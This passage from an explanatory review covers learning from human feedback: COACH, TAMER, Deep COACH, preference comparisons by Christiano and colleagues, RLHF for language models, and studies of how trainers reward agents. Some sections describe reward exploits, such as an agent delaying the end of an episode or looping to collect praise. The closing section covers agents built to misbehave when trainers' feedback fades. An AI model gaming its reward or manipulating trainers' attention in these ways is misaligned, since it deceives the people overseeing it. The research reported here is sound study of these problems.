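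The result for improvement feedback is weaker evidence for COACH than it looks. The program calculated the advantage from the agent's exact probabilities, which no human trainer can see. Q-learning's poor result may also depend on the task, since the algorithm learned well from advantage feedback in the E-COACH paper's tests on a ten-by-ten grid.

The simplified TAMER also updates differently from the original. Knox and Stone's agent moves its prediction towards the feedback it receives, so after many presses worth 1 it predicts about 1. The simplified agent adds a fifth of each signal to its rating, whatever the rating already is, so after 50 such presses its rating is 10. Praise can lower the original's prediction, as it did on the robot, but it can never lower the simplified agent's rating. These simulations therefore don't show how Knox and Stone's version would have performed.

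Wang reports that the improvement feedback arrived on only half of the steps, to imitate a trainer who gets tired. When the researchers varied this proportion, TAMER failed to converge below 60%. COACH performed about equally well at any level from 30% upwards. Q-learning did well with sparse feedback and worse with more.

### Five behaviours on a robot

To try COACH with a human trainer, MacGlashan and colleagues used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it chose to go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The researchers designed image features that indicated where a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder appeared and roughly how far away they were. The trainer, one of the researchers, couldn't see these features. He or she used a Nintendo Wii controller to teach five behaviours:

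- **Push–pull:** approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- **Hide:** back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far.
- **Ball following:** go to the ball.
- **Alternate:** go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- **Cylinder navigation:** go to the cylinder.

COACH learned all five with the same settings. Each took less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked.

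The trainer taught the last two behaviours in stages. For "alternate", the robot learned to approach the ball and turn away when it got close, and then learned to do the same with the cylinder. When the trainer put out both objects, the robot went back and forth between them. For "cylinder navigation", the trainer used lure training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder. The trainer then pressed the +4 button, which credited the whole approach, and afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

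The researchers also trained the robot with TAMER, which learned the first three behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer taught in stages. It failed at lure training because it credited only actions between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the key press, so a reward at the end gave no credit to most of the approach. This failure is little evidence about what feedback means, because it came from how far back TAMER assigned credit. A designer could give TAMER a longer window, as Warnell and colleagues later did for Bowling.

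#### Why a mild reward made TAMER abandon a correct action

TAMER also forgot earlier lessons when it learned something new, so the trainer often had to repeat them. In "alternate", after the lessons with the cylinder, the robot had forgotten some of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed why with a simple test. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer used a burst of rapid rewards to teach it to stay still, then taught it to drive forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward.

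Some made-up numbers show what happened. Suppose the burst of rewards taught the robot to predict feedback of 6 for staying, and it predicts 4 for driving forward. One press is worth 1, which is 5 less than it predicted for staying. If each update closes half of the gap, the new prediction is

6 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = 3.5

This is less than 4, so the robot drives forward. The trainer meant to approve of staying, but the reward was smaller than predicted and so worked as a punishment. A trainer whose praise fades as the agent improves would regularly cause this problem.

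COACH has no prediction to compare the reward with, so any positive feedback makes the action more likely, and a larger amount has a larger effect. But Advise would pass this test too, since it counts each reward in favour of staying. According to Wang, the researchers didn't try Advise or SABL on the robot because earlier work had shown them only in tasks small enough to store in a table. The test is therefore evidence against treating feedback as a number to predict, but it doesn't show that feedback is an advantage.

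The robot study was qualitative. MacGlashan and colleagues reported which behaviours the robot learned, but no scores or results from repeated sessions. The trainer also knew how the algorithm worked and deliberately gave large rewards for large improvements, then fewer as the robot got better. The study shows that COACH can learn quickly from someone who follows its designers' model of feedback, but not whether other people would train this way or how well COACH would do if they didn't.

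### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot relied on image features that the researchers had designed for one ball and one cylinder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues extended COACH to learn from the raw image with a neural network. As in Deep TAMER, they first trained an encoder to compress the image and then froze it. They trained this encoder on 10,000 images from an agent moving at random. Feedback trained only two small layers that turned the compressed image into action probabilities.

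Deep COACH also reuses old feedback. Whenever the trainer presses a key, the agent stores that signal with up to ten of the most recent steps, and at every time step it learns from a random sample of these stored windows. But COACH treats feedback as a judgement of the agent's current behaviour, so old feedback can become outdated. If the trainer praised the second-best of three actions because the agent usually took the worst, that praise is out of date once the agent has learned the best one. Arumugam and colleagues weight each stored step by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. If the agent took the second-best action half the time then and takes it 5% of the time now, the old praise has a tenth of its original influence. However, it still counts as praise even when the trainer would now disapprove of the action.

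Two other changes make the agent respond visibly to feedback. It always takes its most probable action, because switching at random would make it hard for the trainer to tell what they were judging. The update also strongly pushes the action probabilities towards being equal, so a few key presses are enough to change which action is most probable.

Always taking the most probable action creates another mismatch with the theory. If an agent always does the same thing in a given state, V(s) is the value of that action, so that action's advantage is 0. A trainer who judged the agent only against its observed behaviour would therefore give no feedback. The trainers in this study sent mostly negative signals early on, which suggests that they were judging the agent at least partly against the behaviour they wanted.

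#### Two tasks in Minecraft

Arumugam and colleagues tested the agent in a square room in the video game Minecraft, with a gold block in the middle. The agent could go forward, turn left or turn right. One task was to reach the block from a random starting point, and the other was to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. It is hard to write an ordinary reward for the second task, because an agent rewarded at each corner might find one corner and stay there.

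Two of the researchers did the training, and they slowed the game down so they had time to react. They also trained agents with the original COACH, using a linear policy on the same compressed images, and with Deep TAMER.

| Agent | Reaching the block (5 trials) | Walking around the edge (3 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep COACH | Reached it consistently after a few episodes | Learned to circle the room, with brief lapses |
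| Deep TAMER | Reached it consistently after a few episodes | Circled more slowly, with frequent stops |
| COACH | Sometimes failed to reach it at all | No regular pattern |

Deep COACH needed 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals per task. Trainers in Warnell and colleagues' Bowling experiment gave roughly a thousand, though in a different game. In the first task, Deep TAMER eventually performed as well as Deep COACH but needed many signals before its behaviour changed. In the second, it sometimes got stuck turning left and right, because successive key presses credited overlapping stretches of time and so credited both turns.

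Both deep agents sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH nearly always recovered after a few more updates, while in some trials Deep TAMER did not recover. The original COACH could come to favour one action so strongly that no amount of feedback would change its behaviour. This is a risk when every reward makes an action more likely and no prediction limits the increase. The push towards equal probabilities helps Deep COACH avoid this.

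The trainers' feedback declined as the agent improved, and Arumugam and colleagues took this as a sign that feedback depended on the agent's policy. But most of the feedback was negative, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes will receive less punishment even from a trainer whose standards never change. Feedback to Deep TAMER also declined in the first task.

The researchers were careful not to claim that most users would succeed. They knew how the algorithms worked and had tuned the settings informally over a long period. They left testing with inexperienced trainers to future work.

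### A harder test

Wang later compared COACH and TAMER with his own algorithm, which describes tasks as logical formulas, such as "go to the table and then go to the fridge". A simulated trainer taught all three algorithms four basic tasks on a five-by-five grid with four household objects. COACH and TAMER needed far more feedback than Wang's algorithm, and the gap grew when about a third of the signals were wrong. He then tried five more complicated tasks, such as patrolling back and forth between the table and the fridge, and neither COACH nor TAMER learned any of them.

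Wang's algorithm had considerable advantages. It started with a model of how each action would change the agent's position, it only had to choose from a list of possible formulas, and it learned the complicated missions in stages. The simulated trainer also judged each action as right or wrong for the task, so COACH never received the feedback it was designed for, which measures improvement on the agent's current behaviour.

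Wang took the error rate from people he had recruited online to train his own algorithm. Their feedback disagreed with the target task 4,739 times out of 14,505, or 32.7%, and he counted every disagreement as a mistake. If people do reward improvement, some of these may have been praise for a robot that was doing better than before, and his count can't distinguish that praise from mistakes.

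## Fifth view: ask people to compare trajectories instead

Wang could not tell mistakes from praise for improvement because a plus or minus one doesn't show what the trainer was comparing the move with. A trajectory comparison removes that doubt because both trajectories are on the screen.

### The case against numbers

Some early arguments for comparisons were objections to numerical reward in general, whoever supplied it. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point to a simulated medical treatment whose designers gave the patient's death a reward of −60, with no clear basis for choosing −60 over −600. Standard algorithms can't handle a reward of minus infinity, which might seem more fitting, so the designer has to make up a finite number. The problem is milder in football, where a corner kick is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in,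 but it is hard to say by how much.

People already give a lot of feedback without numbers. Chess annotators mark moves on a six-step scale from "blunder" to "excellent", which ranks moves without measuring how many more games a better move would win. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that such feedback is often "more natural and less difficult to acquire". They add that an agent doesn't need exact values to act well, since it only has to identify the best action.

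In other tasks, a person can neither write a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by one such case, swarms of robots. The goal is defined for the whole swarm, so it is unclear what reward each robot should get, and a person cannot demonstrate what a single robot in the swarm should do. But a person can watch a new demonstration by the robots and say whether it is better than the best one so far. In tests on Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment, a couple of dozen of these comparisons were enough to train a competent policy.

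Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, explain why it helps to judge a whole trajectory after the fact. To compare two actions, a person has to know where each will eventually lead. Comparing two states is slightly easier but still takes foresight. With two trajectories, the person can see what happened. This suits people who judge by results, like the Bowling trainers who waited for the pins to fall. But the algorithm then has to work out which moments in the trajectory mattered.

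Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons mainly because they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". This was most noticeable with simulated robots and with new behaviours such as backflips. To score consistently, a person has to remember what a 6 meant an hour ago, but someone comparing two trajectories doesn't have to remember earlier judgments or react quickly.

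These reasons come from experience, and the early papers did little to test them on people. Wirth and colleagues describe a few practical applications, including a robot that learned to hand a bottle to a person, but many of the other algorithms they surveyed had been tested on standard toy problems, with preferences derived from the task's own rewards. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* proposes a method in which an expert compares short runs of two policies from the same state, but according to Christiano and colleagues, the paper's experiments used a simulated expert. When Christiano and colleagues tested scores against comparisons, a program gave both, so that test can't show which is easier for a person.

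### From choices to a reward function

The prosthetic arm and the COACH robot learned only while somebody was giving feedback, which would be hopeless for an Atari game that takes thousands of hours to learn. The solution of Christiano and colleagues was to learn a reward function from the comparisons and let the agent practise on it when nobody was watching. Three processes run at the same time:

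1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The software cuts pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour and sends some of them to a person.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict a reward for each step that would explain the person's choices so far.

The link between rewards and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

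P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the sums. It is 0.5 when the sums are equal, 0.73 for a difference of 1, and 0.95 for a difference of 3. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

In the six-cell grid, this can pick out the moment that mattered. Suppose each clip lasts two moves and the reward model initially predicts a reward of 0 for every move. In clip 1 the agent moves right from Start and then right into Goal. In clip 2 it moves right from Start and then back left. The person prefers clip 1. The model had given that preference a probability of 0.5, so the error is 0.5. In the simplest version of the update, the predicted reward rises by 0.5 for every move in the preferred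 clip and falls by 0.5 for every move in the other.

- Right from Start appears in both clips, so it gains 0.5, loses 0.5 and stays at 0.
- Right from M, into Goal, rises to 0.5.
- Left from M falls to −0.5.

The sums now differ by 1, so the model would predict the same choice with a probability of 0.73. Real clips rarely overlap this neatly, and a single choice usually credits many irrelevant steps. The model needs many comparisons before their effects average out.

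The agent then plans ahead with the learned reward as it would with any other. It can learn that moving right from Start is worthwhile because it leads to M, even though the person never approved of that move. This is the main attraction of treating feedback as reward. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 at 15 steps a second, so a reward about 4.6 seconds away counted half as much as an immediate one. The clips lasted 1.7 seconds, so the agent could plan further ahead than the person could see in a clip.

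For this to work, people have to judge only what happens in the clip, not what it might lead to. Otherwise the algorithm would count the future twice, once in the person's judgment and again when it adds up rewards. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to decide only on events they saw and to ignore how the agent had got there, so having more lives left or being at a higher level was not supposed to count. TAMER, by contrast, needs its trainers to consider what the agent's behavior might lead to.

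This instruction also mattered because the two clips usually began in different situations. Wilson and colleagues had started both runs from the same state, so that any difference came from the behaviour. Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could handle different starting states, since a person might just prefer the clip that started in a better state. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that different starting states make the choices harder to interpret, but their agents still learned.

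#### Mistakes, ties and which clips to show

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose almost at random when two clips are about equally good and almost never make a mistake when one is far better. But people can hit the wrong key even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. Without this allowance, one mistake on a very lopsided pair could badly distort the reward model.

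If the person rates the two as equal, the model learns to bring their sums closer. If the person can't tell, the software discards the pair.

To choose which pairs to show, the researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people those for which the models' predictions differed most. This was a rough way to find informative pairs, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random.

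### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

For the main experiments, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a programmed reward and hid it from the agent. On Atari, they also blacked out the part of the screen that showed the score. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared clips for between half an hour and five hours. The researchers then scored the agents by the hidden reward. They also trained agents for new behaviours that had no programmed reward, and made those comparisons themselves.

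| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Usually a little less effective than the same number of error-free comparisons from a program |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but often short of an agent trained on the real score |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Flipped, landed upright and repeated |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
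| Keeping level with other cars in the driving game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time, but changes in the background confused it |

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. With 1,400 comparisons made by a program, the agents did slightly better than with the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to train on because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

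People sometimes taught the agent more than the hidden reward did. In Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom finds out that passing earns points. The contractors tended to prefer any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their preferences beat one trained on the score with a similar algorithm. On a four-legged robot task, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this worked better than the programmed reward's bonus for staying upright.

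In Qbert, by contrast, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Across most of the Atari games, training on people's comparisons often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer comparisons generated by a program. The contractors made errors, disagreed with one another and worked at uneven rates, so some parts of training got many labels and others very few.

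Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, while the other curves average three to five, so small differences between people and programs could be luck. One of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the eight robot tasks because time was short. The overall finding doesn't depend on these differences. People who couldn't have written the reward trained agents on tasks far more complex than the grids and small robots of earlier work, and they judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

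But people had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When a program supplied all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only about early, clumsy behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. New comparisons would let a person rate such behaviour lower once it appeared.

### A constant that cancels

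Scores have a problem that comparisons partly solve. Suppose a person is generous and adds the same amount, c, to the reward for every step. A clip of k steps then has a total of R + kc instead of R. If both clips have k steps, the formula becomes

P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁ + kc) / (exp(R₁ + kc) + exp(R₂ + kc))

Every term contains the factor exp(kc), so it cancels and leaves

P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

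A generous person and a strict one will therefore choose the same clips, as long as the generosity is uniform. Standards that rise during training don't affect the choice either, because the person judges both clips at the same moment. But favouritism still biases the comparisons. If someone is lenient only when the robot is near the ball, clips near the ball will win more often than they should.

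The cancellation also has a drawback. If adding c never changes a choice, we can't use the choices to work out what c should be. This matters a great deal when the agent's own actions can end the episode, but not when every episode lasts equally long, because then adding c changes each policy's total by the same amount.

On the six-cell grid, let the reward be 1 for entering Goal and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. Suppose the episode ends at Goal or after 100 steps, whichever comes first.

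| Added to every step | Total for the short route (2 steps) | Total for pushing at the wall (100 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 2 | 50 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −50 |

All three versions predict exactly the same choices between clips of equal length. But under the second, the agent does best by never finishing, much as an agent rewarded with praise can collect more of it by going round in a loop. A negative constant can also lead to bad behavior. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls. If the learned reward is 2 lower throughout, each step upright earns −1, and the best policy is to fall over immediately.

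Comparing clips of different lengths would provide some information about c, because kc would differ between them. With c = 0.1, a clip that is five steps longer gains an extra 0.5, which turns an even choice into a 62% preference for it. But this works only if people add up reward over time. Someone who judges a clip by its average quality won't favour the longer one for its length, and the model's estimate of c would be wrong.

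#### How the 2017 experiments avoided the problem

Christiano and colleagues noticed that comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the reward scale, so they shifted the learned rewards to have a mean of 0. This choice is a convention and doesn't reflect what the person wants. It gives any better-than-average step a positive reward, so an agent that is doing well could still gain by delaying the end of a task.

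They also removed episodes of variable length. In the robot tasks, a fall no longer ended the episode but brought a penalty in the hidden reward, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In the Atari games, the agent got no signal that it had lost a life or that a game was over, so its experience was one continuous episode. The agent could no longer change its total reward by ending an episode early or late, so the constant became harmless.

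The researchers made this change for a different reason. They wanted the comparisons to be the agent's only guidance, but had found that endings also reveal information about the task. If an episode stops whenever the robot falls, for example, the agent can learn something about falling without any human feedback. Their results therefore show that comparisons work well in tasks without real endings, but do not show how to set the constant for a task like baking a cake, where the agent should finish and stop.

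One possible answer is to ask people about the ending, by having them compare a clip of the agent carrying on with one in which it has already finished. Similarly, the Atari contractors had to treat any clip that began after the agent had died as average play. The model can learn from their answers how being dead compares with playing on, though somebody still had to decide that "average" was the right answer.

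### What comparisons cost

A comparison gives very little information. Choosing between two clips gives at most one bit, or about 1.6 bits if ties are allowed, so all 5,500 answers for an Atari game would fit in roughly a kilobyte. Pressing a good or bad key doesn't give much more, but the presses come faster and each refers to a shorter stretch of behaviour. Deep TAMER's trainers gave about a thousand signals in 15 minutes. At three to five seconds per comparison, a person would make only 180 to 300 comparisons in that time. Zhang and colleagues also warn that although people give fewer judgments, each may take more time or mental effort because they have to watch two clips.

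Longer clips give people more context. Christiano and colleagues found that with longer clips, the model learned more from each comparison but less from each frame. When clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. The team chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons, but because their clips were short, this took less than ten times as much human time.

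Wirth and colleagues thought the field's biggest problem was that what the algorithms have to learn is complex, so they need either many comparisons or well-chosen features. On toy tasks, the best algorithms typically needed only 5 to 40 comparisons. A chess program that learned to judge positions from annotated games needed 2.12 million comparisons to come close to a good handmade evaluation function, even though it described each position with only 15 features.

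The person also loses the experience of teaching. A Tetris trainer soon saw whether a punishment had worked. A contractor compared pairs of clips, and each answer went into a database. The reward model had to learn from the answers, and the agent then had to practise on the new reward before its behaviour changed. The contractor therefore couldn't try a correction and watch the result, or lead the agent through a task in stages as COACH's trainer did with the ball.

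All that practice takes computing time. Training an Atari agent for 50 million time steps took about a day on a machine with 16 processors and one graphics card. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing cost about $25 and that five hours of human labour, at the US minimum wage, cost about $36. Because the two costs were already similar, they saw little point in reducing the number of comparisons much further. The method suits a company that can train an agent overnight better than someone who wants to teach a robot at home and see it improve the same day.

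### Language models

These drawbacks matter less for a language model, because nobody expects to train one live and written answers are easy to store and compare. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to make it continue stories in a given style and summarise texts. People chose the best of four outputs. The researchers explained that in early trials people had struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. Offering four options also meant that people had to read the prompt only once to judge four candidates.

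In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They argued mainly against training a model only to imitate human-written summaries, because that training doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. A person comparing two summaries can judge the invented fact to be much worse.

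In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the method to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows users' instructions. To collect comparisons faster, they had people rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields 6 comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, which largely makes up for how little a single choice reveals.

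Comparisons still leave the constant undetermined. Ouyang and colleagues noted that shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't affect how well the reward model fits the comparisons, so they set the average reward for answers written by people to 0. But their reward model scores each answer as a whole rather than word by word, so adding a constant raises the scores of long and short answers equally. Unlike the agent on the grid, the language model can't collect more of the constant by delaying the end.

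## How do trainers actually give feedback?

The designers of these methods mostly reasoned about trainers from their own experience, from animal training or from what an algorithm needed. In 2006 Thomaz and colleagues instead recorded what people did when they could teach only with a reward slider. As far as they knew, nobody had reported such results before. They used Sophie's Kitchen, the game in which a Q-learning agent, Sophie, learns to bake a cake, and logged every message a trainer sent and what Sophie was doing at the time.

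### Eighteen people teach Sophie to bake

To bake the cake, Sophie has to put flour and eggs into a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each, so she is unlikely to bake the cake by chance. The 18 participants trained her for as long as they thought necessary. The experimenter then tested how much of the task Sophie could do alone and paid the trainer between $5 and $10 depending on the result. Participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and their answers varied widely.

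The researchers told participants that they could only send Sophie positive or negative messages with the slider, and could not tell Sophie what to do or do anything in the kitchen themselves. The researchers also said that if participants clicked on an object first, Sophie would know the message was about that object. But the learning algorithm ignored the click and treated every message as an ordinary reward. The researchers included the clicks only to find out what trainers had in mind.

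If trainers were giving feedback, nearly all their object messages should have been about the object Sophie had just used. For eight of the 18 participants, fewer than half were. Slow reactions could explain some of this, since a message about the eggs might arrive after Sophie had moved on to the spoon. The researchers therefore looked at positive messages sent about an empty bowl or tray while Sophie faced the shelf. Slow reactions are a less likely explanation for these. Sophie hadn't yet done anything with the object that deserved praise, so the trainer was probably telling her to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants sent messages like this.

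Many trainers confirmed in interviews that they had used object messages to show Sophie what to use next, or had tried to and found that it "didn't seem to work".

Trainers had good reason to try to guide Sophie's next action. At the start, all five objects are on the shelf, so she can pick up any of them or turn left or right, which makes seven actions. If a trainer wants her to start with the bowl but can only judge what she has already done, the trainer has to wait until she happens to choose it. That takes seven tries on average if she chooses at random, whereas pointing at the bowl would tell her which object to pick up right away.

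But the algorithm credited the reward to whatever Sophie had just done. Suppose she has picked up the flour and put it back, and the trainer sends +1 on the bowl to mean "this one next". This teaches her to put the flour back, because the value of that action rises to 0.3 × (−0.04 + 1), or about 0.29, with the settings described earlier and all the values involved starting at 0.

The instructions may have encouraged people to point at objects, because they described the click as a way of telling Sophie "this is what I'm talking about", which could apply to the next object as easily as the last. Other participants said they never understood what object messages meant to her. Many people tried these messages early on and then stopped using them. They may have given up trying to guide her, or they may have continued with ordinary messages, whose target can't be determined from the log.

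### Giving guidance its own channel

Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the agent to suit the trainers. They added a separate guidance channel, so that a person could direct Sophie's attention to an object before she acted and keep the reward slider for judging what she had done. Guidance improved her learning, and the MIT Media Lab reports that an agent designed around people's teaching habits learned more quickly and effectively.

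Guidance should help even if people judge actions no better than before. A reward evaluates an action the agent has already tried, whereas guidance determines which action it tries next, so the agent spends less time on the thousands of states that have nothing to do with baking a cake. The gain is therefore evidence that trainers know something useful that they can't convey through reward. It doesn't show that every forward-looking message in the first study was sensible guidance.

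A trainer can also react to what an agent seems about to do, as the dog owner did with the cupcake. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Breazeal and Stone (2012) redesigned TAMER to accept feedback on intended actions as well as past ones, and used it to teach the robot Nexi to navigate. They point out that because the trainer can punish an intention, such a robot could learn to avoid a catastrophe without first causing one.

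Trainers can give feedback on an action the agent intends to take only if they can see the intention. A dog that wants a cupcake stares at it, but a Q-learning agent gives no sign of what it will do next. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab recommend making the agent's plans visible, for example by having it look at the object it is about to use. A trainer who sees the agent, Sophie, look at the eggs while standing near the oven can object before she uses them.

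### Why trainers praise more than they punish

On average, 69.8% of a trainer's messages to Sophie were positive. An agent earns more praise as it improves, so Thomaz and colleagues checked the first quarter of each session, when Sophie was still far from behaving correctly, and found that most participants already showed a positive bias.

This has a large effect on the reward an agent receives. Trainers sent an average of 0.77 messages per action. If every message had been worth plus or minus 1, the agent would have received an average of about 0.3 per action from the trainer, compared with the game's penalty of 0.04. The agent's incentive to delay finishing depends on how far into the future it counts rewards.

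The researchers suggested two reasons for the bias. First, people may treat the agent as a pupil who needs encouragement, and feel bad about punishing it. Some participants said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive messages. Second, punishment may have seemed to have no effect. If Sophie picks up the wrong object and the trainer punishes her, the algorithm lowers one number in a table, but Sophie is now in a different state and carries on with the object in her hand. The effect shows only when she next faces the same choice, so a trainer may think she is ignoring punishment and stop using it.

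Thomaz and Breazeal tested a remedy for each. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising their *Teachable Robots* (2008), reports that positive and negative rewards evened out when people could also reward the robot itself. This supports the first explanation. If some of the praise was meant to encourage Sophie, trainers would give it through the new channel, leaving their judgements of her actions more balanced.

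The second explanation was that trainers held back punishment because it seemed useless. To test it, the researchers gave punishment a visible effect by having Sophie undo her last action where she could, such as putting down an object she had just picked up. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback for a Social Learning Agent*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal start from the finding that trainers use reward and punishment differently. An agent that also treated them differently learned more efficiently. This makes undoing a good design, but faster learning doesn't by itself show that the explanation is right, because reversing a mistake at once wastes less of Sophie's time whatever the trainer was thinking.

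#### People who thought nobody was learning

A later experiment makes both explanations look incomplete. In *How Humans Teach Agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had 57 students give feedback to TAMER agents playing Tetris. Twenty-seven knew that the agent was learning from them. The other 30 thought they were critiquing a recording, although their agents were learning too. Each key press strengthened the feedback, up to a limit of 4 in either direction.

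Most of the researchers expected people who knew they were teaching to give much less feedback once the agent played reasonably well, which might leave it with less to learn from. Designers might then have to deceive trainers to get the best training from them. Other researchers expected these teachers to pay more attention and train better agents.

The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents cleared similar numbers of lines. A lack of significant differences can just mean that a study was too small, so the researchers also compared the idea of no difference with the alternatives. They found it more than four times as probable, for both feedback and performance. This figure depends on how large a difference the alternatives assume, and the researchers used a standard setting. They concluded that designers don't need to deceive anyone.

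The students who thought they were watching a recording also gave more positive than negative feedback. They had no pupil to encourage and no reason to expect punishment to change anything. However, the researchers compared the amounts of praise and punishment over the whole session, and an agent that learns to play well deserves more praise. The result confirms, in another task, that people praise more than they punish, but it can't show that they are too generous. The first quarter of the Sophie's Kitchen sessions is better evidence of that.

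In Loftin's experiments, people were only slightly more likely to rely on rewards with a cartoon dog than with an arrow, which is also evidence against the idea that trainers favor rewards mainly to spare a creature's feelings. Not all trainers favor rewards, and the researchers who trained Deep COACH in Minecraft sent mostly negative signals early on. They knew from how the algorithm worked that punishment would have an effect.

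### Does feedback fade?

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually check that an agent is learning by plotting its average reward, which should rise. Cobot's average reward fell over its five months of training in LambdaMOO. Total feedback, counting punishments as positive numbers, also fell, so people were not just replacing rewards with punishments. Total feedback fell even for Users M and S, whose preferences Cobot had learned well.

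Isbell and colleagues blamed the fall in reward on satisfaction as well as boredom. Users who were happy with Cobot saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. They concluded that average reward was a poor and perhaps inappropriate measure of success. This is a problem for the view that feedback is a reward to be maximised, because average reward fell while the agent's behaviour was improving.

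Thomaz and colleagues expected the same in Sophie's Kitchen but found the opposite. The number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many participants were sending about one message per action or more. In interviews, participants said they began giving more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response.

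Many trainers described Sophie as learning in stages, with large improvements all at once. This is a fair description of how Q-learning looks to a trainer. Sophie explores more or less at random until she makes a disastrous mistake, and what she has learned shows only when she starts again. The trainers worked this out without knowing the algorithm. Unfortunately, they then gave most of their feedback late in training, although an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent benefits more from early rewards.

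The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. Sophie's trainers took part in a single session and earned more if she baked the cake. Cobot's users were chatting with friends, trained it when they felt like it, and had months to lose interest. The first three quarters of a session also come before the trainer has decided that the agent is good enough. Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers showed both patterns in one sitting, with a rise in the early games and then a sharp fall.

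These findings fit the idea that people give more feedback while they can see it working and stop when they are satisfied or have given up. They also fit the idea that feedback tracks the advantage, which shrinks to zero as an agent settles into its best behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could also explain declining feedback, so they designed their own experiment around the sign of the feedback, because a tired trainer may stop pressing keys but has no reason to switch from praise to punishment.

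#### Agents that misbehaved on purpose

If trainers lose interest when an agent behaves well, the agent might keep their attention by behaving badly. Knox and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, with 79 students. They first changed the instructions, telling students to press a key only if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent. Students in the first experiment had been told to press whenever the agent made a good or bad move, and they responded very often. In the second experiment, the group whose agents worked as before gave less feedback, so a small change of wording can affect how much feedback an agent gets.

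The students trained one of three kinds of TAMER agent:

- **Greedy:** it always chose the placement with the best predicted feedback.
- **Reactive:** it chose worse placements when its trainer's feedback became less frequent.
- **Yoked:** it misbehaved according to the feedback record of a student in the reactive group, so its lapses had nothing to do with its own trainer.

The yoked group was there to separate the effect of misbehaviour in general from the effect of misbehaviour that follows a trainer's silence.

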